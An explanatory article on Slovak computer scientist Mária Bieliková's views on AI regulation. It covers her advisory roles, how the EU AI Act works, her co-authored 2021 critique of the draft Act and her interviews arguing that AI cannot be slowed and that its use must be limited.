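# Mária Bieliková on the EU AI Act and AI regulation

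## Before 2021: Bieliková's route into AI policy and how the AI Act works

Mária Bieliková is a Slovak computer scientist who heads the Kempelen Institute of Intelligent Technologies (KInIT), an independent non-profit research institute in Bratislava. She was a member of the expert group whose ethical guidelines preceded the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, and she has commented on the law since the European Commission proposed it in 2021. The Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is risk-based, which means that the rules are stricter for uses of AI that could do more harm. They range from no special duties to a ban.

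Her research field is user modelling, which means inferring what people know, like or will do next from their behaviour on a screen, so that software can adapt to them. She led a group called Personalized Web at the Slovak University of Technology for 15 years. More recently, she has worked on modelling antisocial behaviour on the web, according to her KInIT profile, *Mária Bieliková*. Her ITAPA conference biography, also titled *Mária Bieliková*, adds misinformation and how it spreads. Her research is closely connected to regulation because much the same technique can pick the next textbook chapter for a student or the next conspiracy video for a teenager. Her profile also lists a 2010 prize for ALEF, an adaptive learning framework. Software of that kind now falls into one of the AI Act's high-risk areas if it assesses what students have learned and uses the result to steer their learning.

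### Her policy posts

The Commission set up its High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence (HLEG) in June 2018 to advise on AI strategy. Bieliková was one of its 52 members. The group finished its work in July 2020. CEVAST's *Mária Bieliková*, a biography from her university years, mentions the HLEG and an earlier seat on the Board of Governors of the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service.

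She and her colleagues founded KInIT the same year, according to an interview for the institute's fifth anniversary (KInIT, 2025). By then she had spent more than 30 years at the Slovak University of Technology, half of them as a full professor, and had been dean of its informatics faculty. KInIT works with companies as well as universities, and some of those partners deploy AI systems. Its staff therefore study the harms of AI while working with firms that have to comply with the rules, which is relevant when the institute takes a position on those rules.

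In Slovakia, Bieliková chaired the Permanent Committee for Ethics and Regulation of AI (CERAI). MIRRI, the ministry for investments, regional development and digital affairs, set it up as an independent advisory body that does not license systems or issue fines. CERAI's *Východiská a zameranie Stálej komisie pre etiku a reguláciu umelej inteligencie*, a statement of aims from May 2021, describes the committee's job as assessing ethical, social and legal questions about AI, issuing opinions and preparing background material for legislation.

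It is unclear whether Bieliková still chairs the committee. She held the post in 2021, and SAPIE's *Maria Bieliková*, a biography for a 2023 event, also lists her as chair. Her KInIT profile says she is "currently" chair, but it uses the same words as a biography KInIT printed in 2021, so the line may be out of date. Her colleague Juraj Podroužek dates his own membership to 2020–2025 in KInIT's *Juraj Podroužek*, which suggests that the membership has changed but does not show whether the chair has. The committee seems to still exist, since MIRRI SR's *Vízia AI pre Slovensko* (2025), a ministry vision paper from December, proposes strengthening its mandate so that it could give opinions on national AI projects. The paper does not name a chair.

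### The HLEG's guidelines and ALTAI

In April 2019 the HLEG published its Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI. "Trustworthy" has a definition there: an AI system should be lawful, ethical and robust, both technically and in its effects on society. The guidelines turn this into seven requirements:

1. Human agency and oversight
2. Technical robustness and safety
3. Privacy and data governance
4. Transparency
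5. Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness
6. Societal and environmental well-being
7. Accountability

A list like this is hard to apply, so the group also wrote a questionnaire. Organisations tried out a first version, and the HLEG released the revised one in July 2020 as the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI). It breaks each requirement into questions that a development team can answer about its own product. For example, the questions on human agency cover whether the system could encourage addictive behaviour or manipulate users, and those on oversight cover whether someone can safely stop it.

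Both documents were voluntary. No company had to fill in ALTAI, no authority checked the answers, and a bad answer carried no penalty.

It is reasonable to treat the guidelines' overall framework as Bieliková's own view, but risky to do the same with any particular sentence. Her KInIT profile lists her as a co-author of the HLEG's reports. However, *Etické usmernenia pre dôveryhodnú umelú inteligenciu*, the Slovak edition of the guidelines, carries a disclaimer that the named members support the overall framework but do not necessarily agree with every statement in it.

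The AI Act later made much of the list binding for high-risk systems, with articles on data governance, transparency, human oversight and robustness. For these systems, it leaves environmental well-being largely to voluntary codes of conduct.

### How the AI Act works

The law mostly regulates uses. The same image-recognition method may face no special duties in a photo album and strict ones at a border crossing. People usually describe the scheme as four levels:

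- **Prohibited practices.** Article 5 bans a short list of uses outright, among them certain kinds of manipulation, social scoring, and scraping faces from the internet to build recognition databases.
- **High-risk systems.** Companies may sell these, and organisations may use them, only if the systems meet a set of requirements.
- **Systems with transparency duties.** People must be able to tell that they are talking to a chatbot or looking at a deepfake.
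- **Everything else.** Spam filters and most video-game AI sit here, with no special duties.

A system can be high-risk in two ways. It may be a product that already needs an outside safety check under EU law, such as a medical device or a lift, or a safety component of such a product. Or its use may be listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes.

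Software that ranks job applicants is high-risk under the AI Act because Annex III covers recruitment. The Act exempts some Annex III systems from the high-risk category if they only do a narrow procedural task, such as sorting files into folders, but never if they profile people. Ranking applicants by their personal characteristics is profiling, so software that does this can't be exempt.

Most of the work falls on the provider, the company that develops the tool and puts its name on it. Before selling it, the provider must:

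- identify the risks to applicants and reduce them, and keep doing so for as long as the tool is in use;
- check that the training data are relevant and representative, and look for bias in them;
- write technical documentation and build in automatic logs;
- give employers usable instructions, including the tool's known limits;
- design the tool so that a person can understand, question and override its output;
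- reach a suitable level of accuracy and cybersecurity.

The system then goes through a conformity assessment, which checks that it meets these requirements. The provider of a hiring tool does this itself and doesn't need an outside auditor. It signs a declaration, applies the CE mark and enters the tool in an EU database. After the sale, it must monitor the tool's performance and report serious incidents. Independent inspectors, which the law calls notified bodies, are involved mainly for some biometric systems and for products that already needed independent inspection.

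The employer must also follow the instructions, put competent people in charge of oversight, keep the logs for at least six months, and tell applicants that it is using the system. A rejected applicant can ask for an explanation of the system's role in the decision.

If the same product also claims to read candidates' emotions from a video interview, it falls under the ban on emotion recognition at work. The Commission's 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices extend that ban to recruitment.

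Article 5 bans social scoring, such as a city combining records of unpaid fines, neighbours' complaints and online posts into one score and using it to decide who gets a nursery place. The ban covers scores based on people's social behaviour or personal traits over time, if the score leads to bad treatment in an unrelated setting or treatment out of proportion to what the person did. The Commission's draft applied the ban only to public authorities. A later compromise text in the Council, where the member states negotiate, dropped that limit, and CERAI (2022) backed the change. The final law binds companies as well. Ordinary credit scoring is legal but classed as high-risk under Annex III.

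A social-media recommender is the case closest to Bieliková's research and the one the AI Act regulates least. An ordinary feed-ranking system is not in Annex III. It would become high-risk if its provider intended it to sway votes, and illegal if it used manipulative techniques that distorted people's choices and caused or were likely to cause significant harm. A feed tuned to keep people scrolling will rarely meet the test for a ban. Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, requires the largest platforms to assess the risks their recommenders pose to society, but those rules are separate from the AI Act's checks on a hiring tool. In 2021 Bieliková and her co-authors asked for some social-media recommenders to be added to Annex III.

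General-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, fit badly into a scheme organised by use, because nobody can list their uses in advance. The 2021 proposal had no separate chapter for them, and lawmakers added one during the negotiations. Every provider of such a model must now document it, give information to companies that build on it, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of open-source models have somewhat lighter duties. Providers of the most capable models must also test for systemic risks, reduce them, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft. The law presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations.

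Supervision is split the same way. The AI Office, part of the Commission, oversees general-purpose models. For most other systems, each member state names its own authorities, which can demand documents, order a product off the market and impose fines. A prohibited practice can cost a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Because so many providers assess their own systems before selling them, enforcement depends heavily on whether the national authorities have the staff to check afterwards. Teraz.sk's *Vláda* (2026) reported that MIRRI is to coordinate this work in Slovakia under a law due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

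### The timetable

The AI Act applies in stages, and the schedule has changed. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments in its *Návrh nariadenie Európskeho parlamentu a Rady, ktorým sa menia nariadenia (EÚ) 2024/1689* (2025). The resulting law, the Digital Omnibus, has been in force since July 2026. It postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems and added a ban on "nudification" apps, which make fake nude images of real people.

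| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| April 2021 | The Commission proposes the AI Act |
| August 2024 | The AI Act enters into force |
| February 2025 | The first bans on prohibited practices apply |
| August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models start |
| August 2026 | The Act becomes generally applicable |
| December 2026 | The ban on nudification apps applies |
| December 2027 | High-risk duties start for Annex III systems (originally August 2026) |
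| August 2028 | High-risk duties start for AI in regulated products (originally August 2027) |

So a company that sells a hiring tool in December 2026 does not yet have to meet the high-risk requirements, although data-protection and anti-discrimination law already apply to it.

### The evidence for her views

The public record of Bieliková's views on AI regulation is thinner than her list of posts would suggest. Only one document discusses the law in detail, the 2021 paper *Stance on the Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament* by Matúš Mesarčík, Sára Soľárová and colleagues, on which she is the last of four authors. She put her name to the whole text, but it does not indicate who wrote which part. Some of the finer points probably came from Mesarčík, who specialises in technology law, and Soľárová, who had just written a thesis on deepfakes.

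Her own words come mostly from interviews and events, where regulation is often a side topic. KInIT's *Mária Bieliková about the future of artificial intelligence* (2024) announces an interview with the Slovak technology site Živé.sk that does cover regulation. WeLiveSecurity, a site run by the security company ESET, interviewed her about creativity and other topics. KInIT's *Artificial intelligence in war conflicts and on the internet* points to an appearance on Czech Television, and Radio Slovakia International's *The AI of the future* is a general conversation about whether AI will help or harm people. At an ITAPA conference she presented an award for trustworthy AI products, which ITAPA's *Announcement of the AI Awards* describes as partly a way to prepare for the coming European rules.

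Committee and institute texts are harder to attribute to Bieliková personally. CERAI adopted its 2022 opinion on the draft law by a vote, and the text names no members, so it does not show how she voted. CERAI's *Stance on the Ethical Questions of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023) is likewise a joint statement. KInIT, the institute she runs, has also made submissions on AI rules that do not name her. They show what the institute has argued, but quoting them as her personal opinion would be a guess.

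## 2021: the changes she and her co-authors wanted in the draft AI Act

Mesarčík and colleagues published their paper on the draft AI Act on 28 September 2021, five months after the European Commission proposed the law. They welcomed the plan to regulate AI but raised ten concerns. They wanted stricter rules for deepfakes and for social media that profits from disinformation. But they wanted a narrower definition of AI, and they opposed a general ban on remote biometrics, the technology that recognises people at a distance, for example by their faces.

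The first eight concerns are about which systems the law should cover and what it should require of them. The last two, on EU supervision and fines for public authorities, are about enforcement. All are joint positions of Bieliková and her co-authors.

### The definition of AI

The draft defined an AI system as software developed with at least one technique from a list and able to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. The list covered machine learning, logic- and knowledge-based methods such as expert systems, and statistical approaches, including search and optimisation.

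Bieliková and her co-authors thought this would make the law cover many systems that didn't belong under it, and they singled out the statistical group. Statistics is so common in software that a spreadsheet forecasting next month's sales could arguably have counted as AI.

They proposed two changes to the wording. The finished software would have to "comprise" a listed technique, so using one during development would no longer be enough. The software would also have to "directly or indirectly influence generated outputs". In addition, they wanted a binding test of intelligent behaviour. Experts would choose the criteria, which might include adaptability, human-likeness, sensing, comprehending or learning.

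Only the extra test, for human-likeness, clearly narrows the definition. She and her co-authors also meant the change from software that generates an output to software that indirectly influences one as a limit, but the new category is, if anything, wider. Human-likeness would also be an odd test, since a credit-scoring model can do a lot of damage without resembling a person.

The final text, the European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), does not list techniques in its definition of an AI system. It defines one as a machine-based system that has some autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs. The system "may" also be adaptable, but does not have to be. Recital 12 (recitals are the non-binding explanations at the start of an EU law) excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, such as a simple payroll program. It lists machine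 learning and logic- and knowledge-based methods as techniques that enable inference, but omits the draft's statistical group. Bieliková and her co-authors therefore got a definition based on what a system can do, but not the tests they suggested.

### Vague bans

The authors generally agreed with the draft's bans on subliminal manipulation, exploiting vulnerable groups, social scoring by public authorities and, with exceptions, live biometric identification by police in public places. But they complained that the Commission had disclosed only part of its evidence for these choices and had left some terms vague. For example, they thought the ban on subliminal techniques might cover marketing algorithms whose choice of adverts led to discrimination. They asked for more evidence and official guidelines.

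The final wording is somewhat clearer. It bans a manipulative technique only if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The terms "appreciably" and "significant" are still open to interpretation.

KInIT commented on the prohibited practices again in January 2025. The guidelines came on 4 February, two days after the bans began to apply. They are non-binding and have been available in all the EU's official languages only since 29 July 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. A Slovak company may therefore have waited almost six months to read them in Slovak.

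Later evidence came from the Commission's review of the bans and Annex III, which the Act requires every year. For the first review, the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), officials sorted 3,791 AI incidents from an OECD database, most of them taken from media coverage. They selected about 30% for closer analysis, and roughly two-thirds of those raised questions about the bans. This analysis is useful for finding gaps but does little to justify the original choices. The Commission also warns that the databases are neither complete nor fully verified.

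### Missing high-risk areas

The paper asked for three additions to Annex III:

- **Environment and climate.** The authors' example was AI that uses excessive computing power, and so causes carbon emissions, for a marginal gain in performance.
- **Transport.** The draft covered it only as part of critical infrastructure, so they feared that other risky uses would escape.
- **The attention economy, where it spreads disinformation.** If a social network gives disinformation a place to spread and profits from the attention, they argued, its AI systems should count as high-risk.

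Under the draft, remote biometric systems that escaped the ban in Article 5 still fell under Annex III. By analogy, Bieliková and her co-authors wanted Annex III to cover attention-economy systems, such as social media, that did not amount to subliminal manipulation.

This would have been difficult to write into the law. Annex III classifies systems by their intended use, and no platform lists spreading disinformation as the intended use of its feed. A regulator would first have to decide what counts as disinformation and then whether the platform profits from it. The environmental example has a similar problem, because energy consumption depends more on how developers build and run a model than on what people use it for.

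They also criticised the procedure for updating the list. The Commission could add new uses quickly by delegated act, which lets it amend parts of a law itself, but only within the existing areas. Adding a new area required the full legislative procedure, which can take years. Bieliková and her co-authors expected the Commission to squeeze new uses into areas where they didn't fit, while other risky systems went unregulated. They pointed to the EU's law on electronic identification as a faster model, because it lets the Commission set technical details in implementing regulations. The comparison is a bit weak, since a new high-risk area would put a whole industry under new duties, which is more than a technical detail.

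Lawmakers added none of the three areas. The final Annex III covers AI in road traffic only where it is a safety component. The Commission must take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes rules for cars, trains and aircraft under separate transport laws. The entry closest to the social-media request covers systems intended to influence an election or how people vote. The Commission still can't add an area by itself. By August 2028, and every four years after that, it must report on whether new areas are needed.

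In the 2026 review, the European Commission found a significant number of incidents involving political disinformation, largely deepfake videos and images, that no entry in Annex III clearly covers. It promised to clarify some of these cases in guidelines. It also put addictive design on a list for monitoring, because it thinks the existing bans already cover the most harmful cases and other EU laws may help. About a fifth of the 547 responses to its consultation suggested changes to Annex III. The Commission counted people who skipped the question as satisfied with Annex III, so the other four-fifths are weak evidence that the annex is complete.

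### A binding ethics check

The fourth request was the closest to Bieliková's earlier work with the HLEG, the expert group that wrote the ALTAI self-assessment questionnaire. The draft mentioned ethics only in its recitals, and its explanatory memorandum referred briefly to ALTAI and the group's guidelines. Bieliková and her co-authors wanted the recitals to name ALTAI and the conformity assessment to include a compulsory check of ethical risks. These changes would have given the questionnaire legal weight.

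ALTAI's open questions work well for a team looking for problems in its own product. But an authority doing a legal check needs a standard for deciding that an answer is wrong, and the paper doesn't propose one.

Under Recital 7 of the final Act, the rules for high-risk systems should take the HLEG's guidelines into account. But the self-assessment procedure in Annex VI has no separate ethics step. The provider checks its quality management and technical documentation against the law, then checks that its design process and monitoring plans match the documentation. The duty to identify risks to health, safety and fundamental rights does cover some ethical questions.

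### Systems already on the market

Under the draft, a high-risk system already in use when the rules took effect would be exempt unless its design or purpose changed significantly. Bieliková and her co-authors called this a "double-track effect", because two similar products could face very different duties depending on when they were launched.

They accepted that an old system can't meet every requirement, since nobody can go back and collect its training data properly. But its provider can still write technical documentation, monitor how the system performs and report serious incidents. They therefore proposed applying part of the law to old systems and defining "significant change" more clearly.

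The final Act keeps the exemption for most systems, but providers and users of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030, even if the systems have not changed. A hiring tool that a private firm bought before the cut-off date can stay outside the high-risk rules indefinitely unless it is significantly redesigned, while one intended for a ministry can't. The Act also defines a closely related term, "substantial modification", as an unplanned change that affects a system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

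### Transparency

The draft required providers of high-risk systems to give information to the organisations that used them. It included a few specific duties to inform the general public, such as telling people that they were talking to a chatbot. The authors thought this was too little. They also thought data-protection law did not solve the problem, because three years after it took effect, lawyers still disagreed about when its rules on automated decisions applied, and many organisations assumed that they didn't.

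At the same time, they admitted that researchers could not yet make AI systems transparent in general. They proposed a broad clause requiring transparency, with the details left to delegated acts that the Commission could adopt as the technology improved. This would let the rules keep up with research, but companies would not know exactly what they had to do until the Commission adopted those acts.

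The final law still lists specific duties, more of them than the draft did. In the European Commission's online edition of the current text, *Article 50* requires providers of generative AI to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-detectable form. The marking must be reliable "as far as this is technically feasible", taking the state of the art into account. Codes of practice supply the details, and the Commission may write common rules if it finds a code inadequate. This is close to the authors' idea of filling in details later, but it covers only the marking and labelling of AI content, not transparency in general.

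### Deepfakes

The Commission planned only minimal transparency duties for deepfakes, as the memorandum in the Slovak edition of the draft, the European Commission's *Návrh nariadenia Európskeho parlamentu a Rady, ktorým sa stanovujú harmonizované pravidlá* (2021), explains. Whoever used AI to make one had to disclose that it was artificial. Mesarčík, Bieliková and their co-authors argued that a label does not undo the effect of what people have seen:

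1. A disclosure rule works only if people who see the label can discount the fake and still form an accurate opinion.
2. It matters when they see the label, and the draft did not distinguish between a warning before people engage with a video and one afterwards.
3. People tend to believe information they recognise, even if it is false and fact-checkers have disputed it.
4. People also favour information that they can process quickly, which psychologists call processing fluency. A realistic video of a familiar politician is very easy to process.
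5. A viewer can therefore read the label and still come away believing the content.

They also argued that the draft treated deepfakes inconsistently. It classed other systems as high-risk because they might violate fundamental rights, and deepfakes can do that too, through revenge porn, harassment of women and the impersonation of political leaders. The Commission had not explained why it treated deepfakes differently. The authors concluded that deepfakes should be classed as high-risk, that society should decide which uses are unacceptable, and that the law should also cover machine-written fake news.

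The psychological part is plausible, but the study they cite for the third step is about fake news in general, and they infer that it also applies to labelled video. Revenge porn is a more direct example, because it can humiliate the person in it even if every viewer knows it is fake.

High-risk status may not have solved the problem. High-risk systems are legal, and most duties fall on the company that provides the tool. Documentation and risk management might have made large providers more careful, but they would not have stopped someone from misusing a tool already in circulation. A viewer who believes a labelled video would presumably also believe one from a system that had passed a conformity assessment.

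In the final Act, deepfakes are not a high-risk category. People who use AI professionally to make them must disclose that they are artificial by the time someone is first exposed to them. This partly meets the complaint about timing. A similar rule covers AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

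#### The ban on nudification apps

The law has since gone further on sexual deepfakes than the 2021 paper proposed. The Commission concluded in its 2026 review that the existing bans on manipulation did not cover AI that makes sexual images of real people without their consent, because such systems do not manipulate the victims into harmful behaviour. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) closed this gap by adding a prohibited practice that also covers child sexual abuse material. The ban applies from 2 December 2026.

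Companies may not offer AI systems intended to make such material. They also may not offer a general image generator that can foreseeably and repeatably produce it, unless they have taken reasonable measures to prevent this, such as filters or training the model to refuse. Users break the law if they deliberately generate the material with any tool. For non-consensual intimate material, the ban covers only realistic depictions, not cartoons, and it excludes images that the person has explicitly agreed to.

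In *Addition to the AI Act*, a policy brief from the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026) welcomed the plan but warned that the ban must not cover legitimate uses. Bieliková has made no known public statement about the plan. A fake video of a politician giving a speech still normally needs only a label, unless it meets the conditions of another ban.

### Remote biometrics

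The four authors disagreed with much of the data-protection community on biometrics. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data-protection authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, had called for a general ban on remote biometrics in public spaces. AlgorithmWatch had made the same call in an open letter.

The usual argument for a ban is that a camera has to scan everyone in a square to find one person on a list. People who know this may stay away from a protest even if the police never misuse the data. Limits on how long the police keep the recordings do not remove this effect.

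Mesarčík and colleagues acknowledged that remote biometrics could have a chilling effect but thought a ban would waste an opportunity. They pointed to security at airports and sports events, and to the convenience of passing through checkpoints without stopping. They compared the technology to showing an identity card at the entrance to a building that logs its visitors. They thought existing law, mainly the EU's data-protection regulation (GDPR), already dealt with many of the risks and the AI Act could deal with the rest. They wanted remote biometrics to be classed as high-risk or "restricted", with clear purposes and limits on how long operators could keep data.

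The identity-card comparison is the weakest part. Someone who shows a card knowingly takes part in the check, whereas a passer-by under a camera may not. The final Act makes the same distinction. Comparing a traveller's face with their passport photo is "verification", which the high-risk entry for remote identification excludes. Scanning a stadium crowd for people on a list is remote identification, so a club that did this would be using a high-risk system and would also have to comply with the GDPR, which restricts the use of biometric data to identify people. The authors cited the GDPR as a safeguard, but it may rule out one of their own examples.

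The final Act keeps a ban, with exceptions, on live identification by police in public places. Police may use it only to search for missing people and victims of certain crimes, to prevent a specific and imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find suspects in serious crimes. A country must first pass a law allowing it, and a court or independent authority must approve each use in advance. In urgent cases, police can start without approval and request it within 24 hours.

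It isn't clear whether the authors wanted the draft's police ban lifted. They argued against a "general ban", but earlier in the same paper they broadly accepted the draft's prohibitions, which included the police ban.

### How the eight requests fared

None of the eight requests was adopted in full. Where the final text matches a request, lawmakers may not have been following this paper, since other organisations were asking for some of the same changes. The results in the table are based on the main request in each concern.

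| Concern | Main request | Final 2024 Act | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of AI | Narrower, with tests such as adaptability | Based on inference; adaptability optional | Partly adopted |
| Prohibited practices | Clearer terms, more evidence, guidelines | Clearer harm test; guidelines followed in 2025 | Partly adopted |
| Annex III | Add environment, transport and attention economy; faster updates | No such areas; new areas still need new legislation | Not adopted |
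| Ethics | Compulsory ethics check linked to ALTAI | Recital cites the HLEG's guidelines; no separate check | Not adopted |
| Systems already on the market | Apply some duties to them | Deadline for public-sector systems; most others exempt | Partly adopted |
| Transparency | General clause, details later | Specific duties; codes of practice for AI content | Partly adopted |
| Deepfakes | Class as high-risk and cover text | Labels only, including for some text | Not adopted |
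| Remote biometrics | High-risk or restricted, no general ban | Mostly high-risk; live police use banned with exceptions | Partly adopted |

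## 2021 to early 2025: her interviews on innovation, protection and slowing AI down

Bieliková sounded less hopeful about the AI Act when she spoke for herself. She and her co-authors had used their 2021 paper to welcome the plan to regulate AI and ask for changes. In a book interview from the same year, she said she didn't think regulation, including the Commission's draft, would solve the problem. In her interviews of late 2024 and early 2025, she argued more broadly that nobody could slow AI down as things stood, so society had to study its effects and limit its use.

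### Two interviews from 2021

In her interview book *10 slovenských vedcov • 10 rozhovorov • 10 výziev*, written during 2021, Settey Hajdúchová (2022) asked Bieliková whether businesses see ethical review as a brake. Bieliková agreed that ethics can slow development somewhat. She compared this to nuclear physics, where more thought about the consequences during the Second World War might have changed how the war ended, but might also have left the world without nuclear power stations. She still wanted people to face such dilemmas early, because others were already misusing the technology.

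Bieliková worried about how Europe would apply the draft law. She thought it might hold back development without solving anything if it became a business in which companies earned money from certificates without analysing the risks, and if nobody could punish unethical conduct. People willing to act unethically would find a way around it.

The final Act formally addresses the second condition with large fines. It is harder to judge whether it addresses the first. Most Annex III providers assess themselves, which leaves less room for a trade in certificates, but a company can fill in its own paperwork just as thoughtlessly.

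She was firmer on social scoring. Her Slovak wording can mean either that the EU should ban it completely or that it was expected to. She objected that data show roughly what people do but not what they intend, and that automatic conclusions will contain errors people can't spot. She also thought that giving or refusing someone a service because of an automatic score was incompatible with European values. On live face recognition in public places, she only mentioned that a ban was under discussion.

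She also liked Czech AI researcher Michal Pěchouček's suggestion that people should be able to sell their personal data, because a price would make them notice its value. But she feared that some would sell their freedom too, if the offer came with a convincing story. At a minimum, she wanted people to know what companies do with their data, which models include it and what those models infer.

Radio Slovakia International's interview with Bieliková about whether AI will be a gift or a tool of surveillance most likely dates from May 2021. The same episode of *Slovakia Today* carried the fourth round of a listeners' competition. *Once there was a castle* (2021) gives the competition's dates as February to November of that year, and listeners had until 31 May to answer the fourth round. According to the station's summary, Bieliková thought AI could turn out either way, depending on who controls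 it and which ethical principles guide its development.

### Interviews that KInIT announced

For three other interviews, KInIT published lists of topics without her answers. In the first, she and Juraj Podroužek discussed ethical and security problems on the programme Svet:24 (KInIT, *Mária Bieliková and Juraj Podroužek on current development of Artificial Intelligence*, 2023).

The Živé.sk interview, which KInIT announced on 23 January 2024, is the most relevant to regulation. KInIT says the topics include the "necessity" of regulating AI and why state support for research is crucial. This suggests that she favoured both, but the wording is KInIT's and doesn't show which rules she wanted or how much she thought the state should pay.

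The date of the Czech Television interview is unknown because KInIT's announcement is undated. The topics included whether AI could start a nuclear war on its own and whether countries regulate AI weapons sufficiently, but the announcement doesn't include her answers. In the 2021 book, she told Settey Hajdúchová that two or three years earlier she would have named autonomous weapons as the greatest threat from intelligent technologies, but that she had become more worried about disinformation and manipulation through online platforms. She gave a similar answer on 23 December 2024 to Beňo (2024) in *Slovak computer scientist*, an interview for The Slovak Spectator, where she named two threats, the use of AI to cause harm directly and its use to influence people's opinions without their noticing.

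### Why she thinks nobody can slow AI down

Her fullest argument is in the undated ESET interview on WeLiveSecurity. It comes from early 2025, since she mentions that OpenAI announced its o3 model before the end of 2024 and that the AI Awards for 2025 were under way. ESET is a partner of KInIT and had just given her its science award. The interviewer did not press her on the details.

Bieliková's starting point was how little people understand AI. She said engineers know the core principles of large models, but the models can develop skills that nobody can fully explain, and society knows even less about what happens to the people who use them. She compared this to making a product without asking who should buy it and why, but thought AI was more serious because the buyers already exist. She added that perhaps most of them "don't even want to know".

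She had given a more concrete example in the 2021 book. People with creative jobs lose little when a navigation app plans their route, but planning it themselves may be some of the mental exercise left to people whose work gives them less to think about. She thought society could drift towards authoritarian rule if the second group became too large. The claim about mental exercise is plausible, though she offered no measurements. The step from lost skills to authoritarianism needs much more support than she gave it.

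In one interview, Bieliková attributed the pace of AI to a global race and to the concentration of wealth in private companies and certain parts of the world. She therefore thought slowing down was impossible "without a paradigm shift". Later in the interview she said, without this condition, that progress can't be stopped or slowed. In her view, it slows by itself only when people find it hard to improve on existing results or run out of resources, since training large models is very expensive.

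In a late 2024 radio interview with Haraj for *Women in Science*, Bieliková said she was happy with how things were going but thought they were perhaps moving "a little too fast" and that people weren't prepared.

Her own exception, that AI slows down when resources run out, weakens the claim. It implies that a government could in principle slow AI by taxing or rationing computing power. No government wants to go first because of the race, but that doesn't make slowing AI impossible.

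A later event also counts against her view, because it showed that a government can take leading models off the market, at least for a few weeks. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Anthropic restored them on 1 July.

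Bieliková gave the ESET interview well over a year before the order, and she has made no known public comment on it. Her best reply would probably be that withdrawing a model is different from slowing development. A company that can't sell its latest model can still train the next one, and its competitors can keep developing theirs. This seems right, and most of her claim would still hold. She could also argue that government control over releases is the kind of paradigm shift she meant. That reply is weaker because she never explained the term. If any successful slowdown counts as a paradigm shift, nothing could prove her wrong.

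### Limits on use

Bieliková thinks AI can't be slowed, so she wants protection to come through research into its impact from the start of development and through boundaries on its use.

Bieliková didn't discuss whether the race that prevents any slowdown might also prevent boundaries. A reasonable answer is that a country can limit what companies sell in its own market without waiting for its rivals, whereas slowing AI worldwide requires most of the leading countries to agree. The American order supports this part of her argument, since one government acted alone.

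She gave children's access to chatbots as an example of a missing boundary. Countries prohibit drinking before 18 or 21, she said, yet adults often let children chat with AI systems without hesitation. Children can easily liken these systems to humans and trust them without understanding the content.

The comparison with alcohol is a good reminder that societies already keep some legal products away from children, but it is less useful as a model for a law. Alcohol is much the same for every buyer, while a chatbot can be a maths tutor or a companion that flatters a lonely teenager. A shop assistant can judge most customers' age by sight, but a website would have to check everyone, including adults, and so collect more personal data. Bieliková named no age for chatbots and didn't say whether the state, companies or parents should set the limit, so her remark does not show that she supports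 a legal ban.

The AI Act sets no minimum age for chatbots. Its ban on exploiting vulnerable groups protects children only where significant harm results or is likely. Requiring disclosure that a chatbot is a machine does little to reduce misplaced trust, because a child may believe it for that very reason. Bieliková and her co-authors made a related point about deepfake labels in 2021.

She was more cautious about limits on research. When Beňo asked which rules restricted research, she mentioned that the AI Act had come into force that August and that the EU and its members were still preparing to apply it. She did not call the Act too strict. Researchers had faced many limits before it, she said, and she expected trustworthiness to become as normal a requirement as a good user experience. But she wanted a balance between the uncertainty of a new technology and the desire to try new approaches.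 She thought both researchers and the people who check compliance needed the courage to try things while keeping fundamental values in mind.

The Act exempts AI developed solely for scientific research, but not models that go into commercial products. Bieliková saw the move from research to product as one of the main difficulties. A model trained on data collected for research may have to change before a company can use it lawfully, and it must still work well enough afterwards to be worth using. In the WeLiveSecurity interview, she recommended being transparent about the data from the start.

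### Who should pay for research on AI's effects

Bieliková wants society to invest at least as much in research on how technology affects people as in the technology itself. Taken literally, this would be an enormous sum, given what she says about the cost of training AI. She gave no figure, so her demand is probably best read as a statement of priorities.

KInIT's own work gives an idea of what she has in mind. By early 2025 its researchers were testing how well language models could generate disinformation, including versions personalised for the reader, and how readily they did so. In the 2021 book, she described an earlier project that used simulated users to count how many clicks it took to enter an information bubble on YouTube and how many to get out. The results varied by topic, and YouTube's recommendations of videos with false content had not improved since previous similar studies.

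Such audits are fairly quick and don't need the company's code, but they measure what a platform recommends, not what viewers come to believe. Effects on belief take longer to study, and more money helps only up to a point, because a ten-year study of children takes ten years regardless of funding. This is a problem for her argument, since the children will be using different systems by then.

She said research on the properties and effects of models has no direct commercial value, so private companies are unlikely to support it voluntarily on a large scale. But she also feared that the public sector had "no chance" of dealing with disinformation and other pressing issues without large companies' help, especially when politicians use AI to gain popularity.

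Her answer is for researchers and companies to cooperate. Academics and people from several companies founded KInIT together, and she wants companies to treat trustworthy AI as a key topic of corporate social responsibility. But that is voluntary too, so it doesn't close the gap she described. A compulsory levy on AI developers might, though there is no record of her proposing one. Company money also creates a conflict of interest when researchers study the funder's products. She mentioned that KInIT has an ethics board, but didn't say how it would protect findings that a sponsor dislikes.

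### Researchers in policymaking

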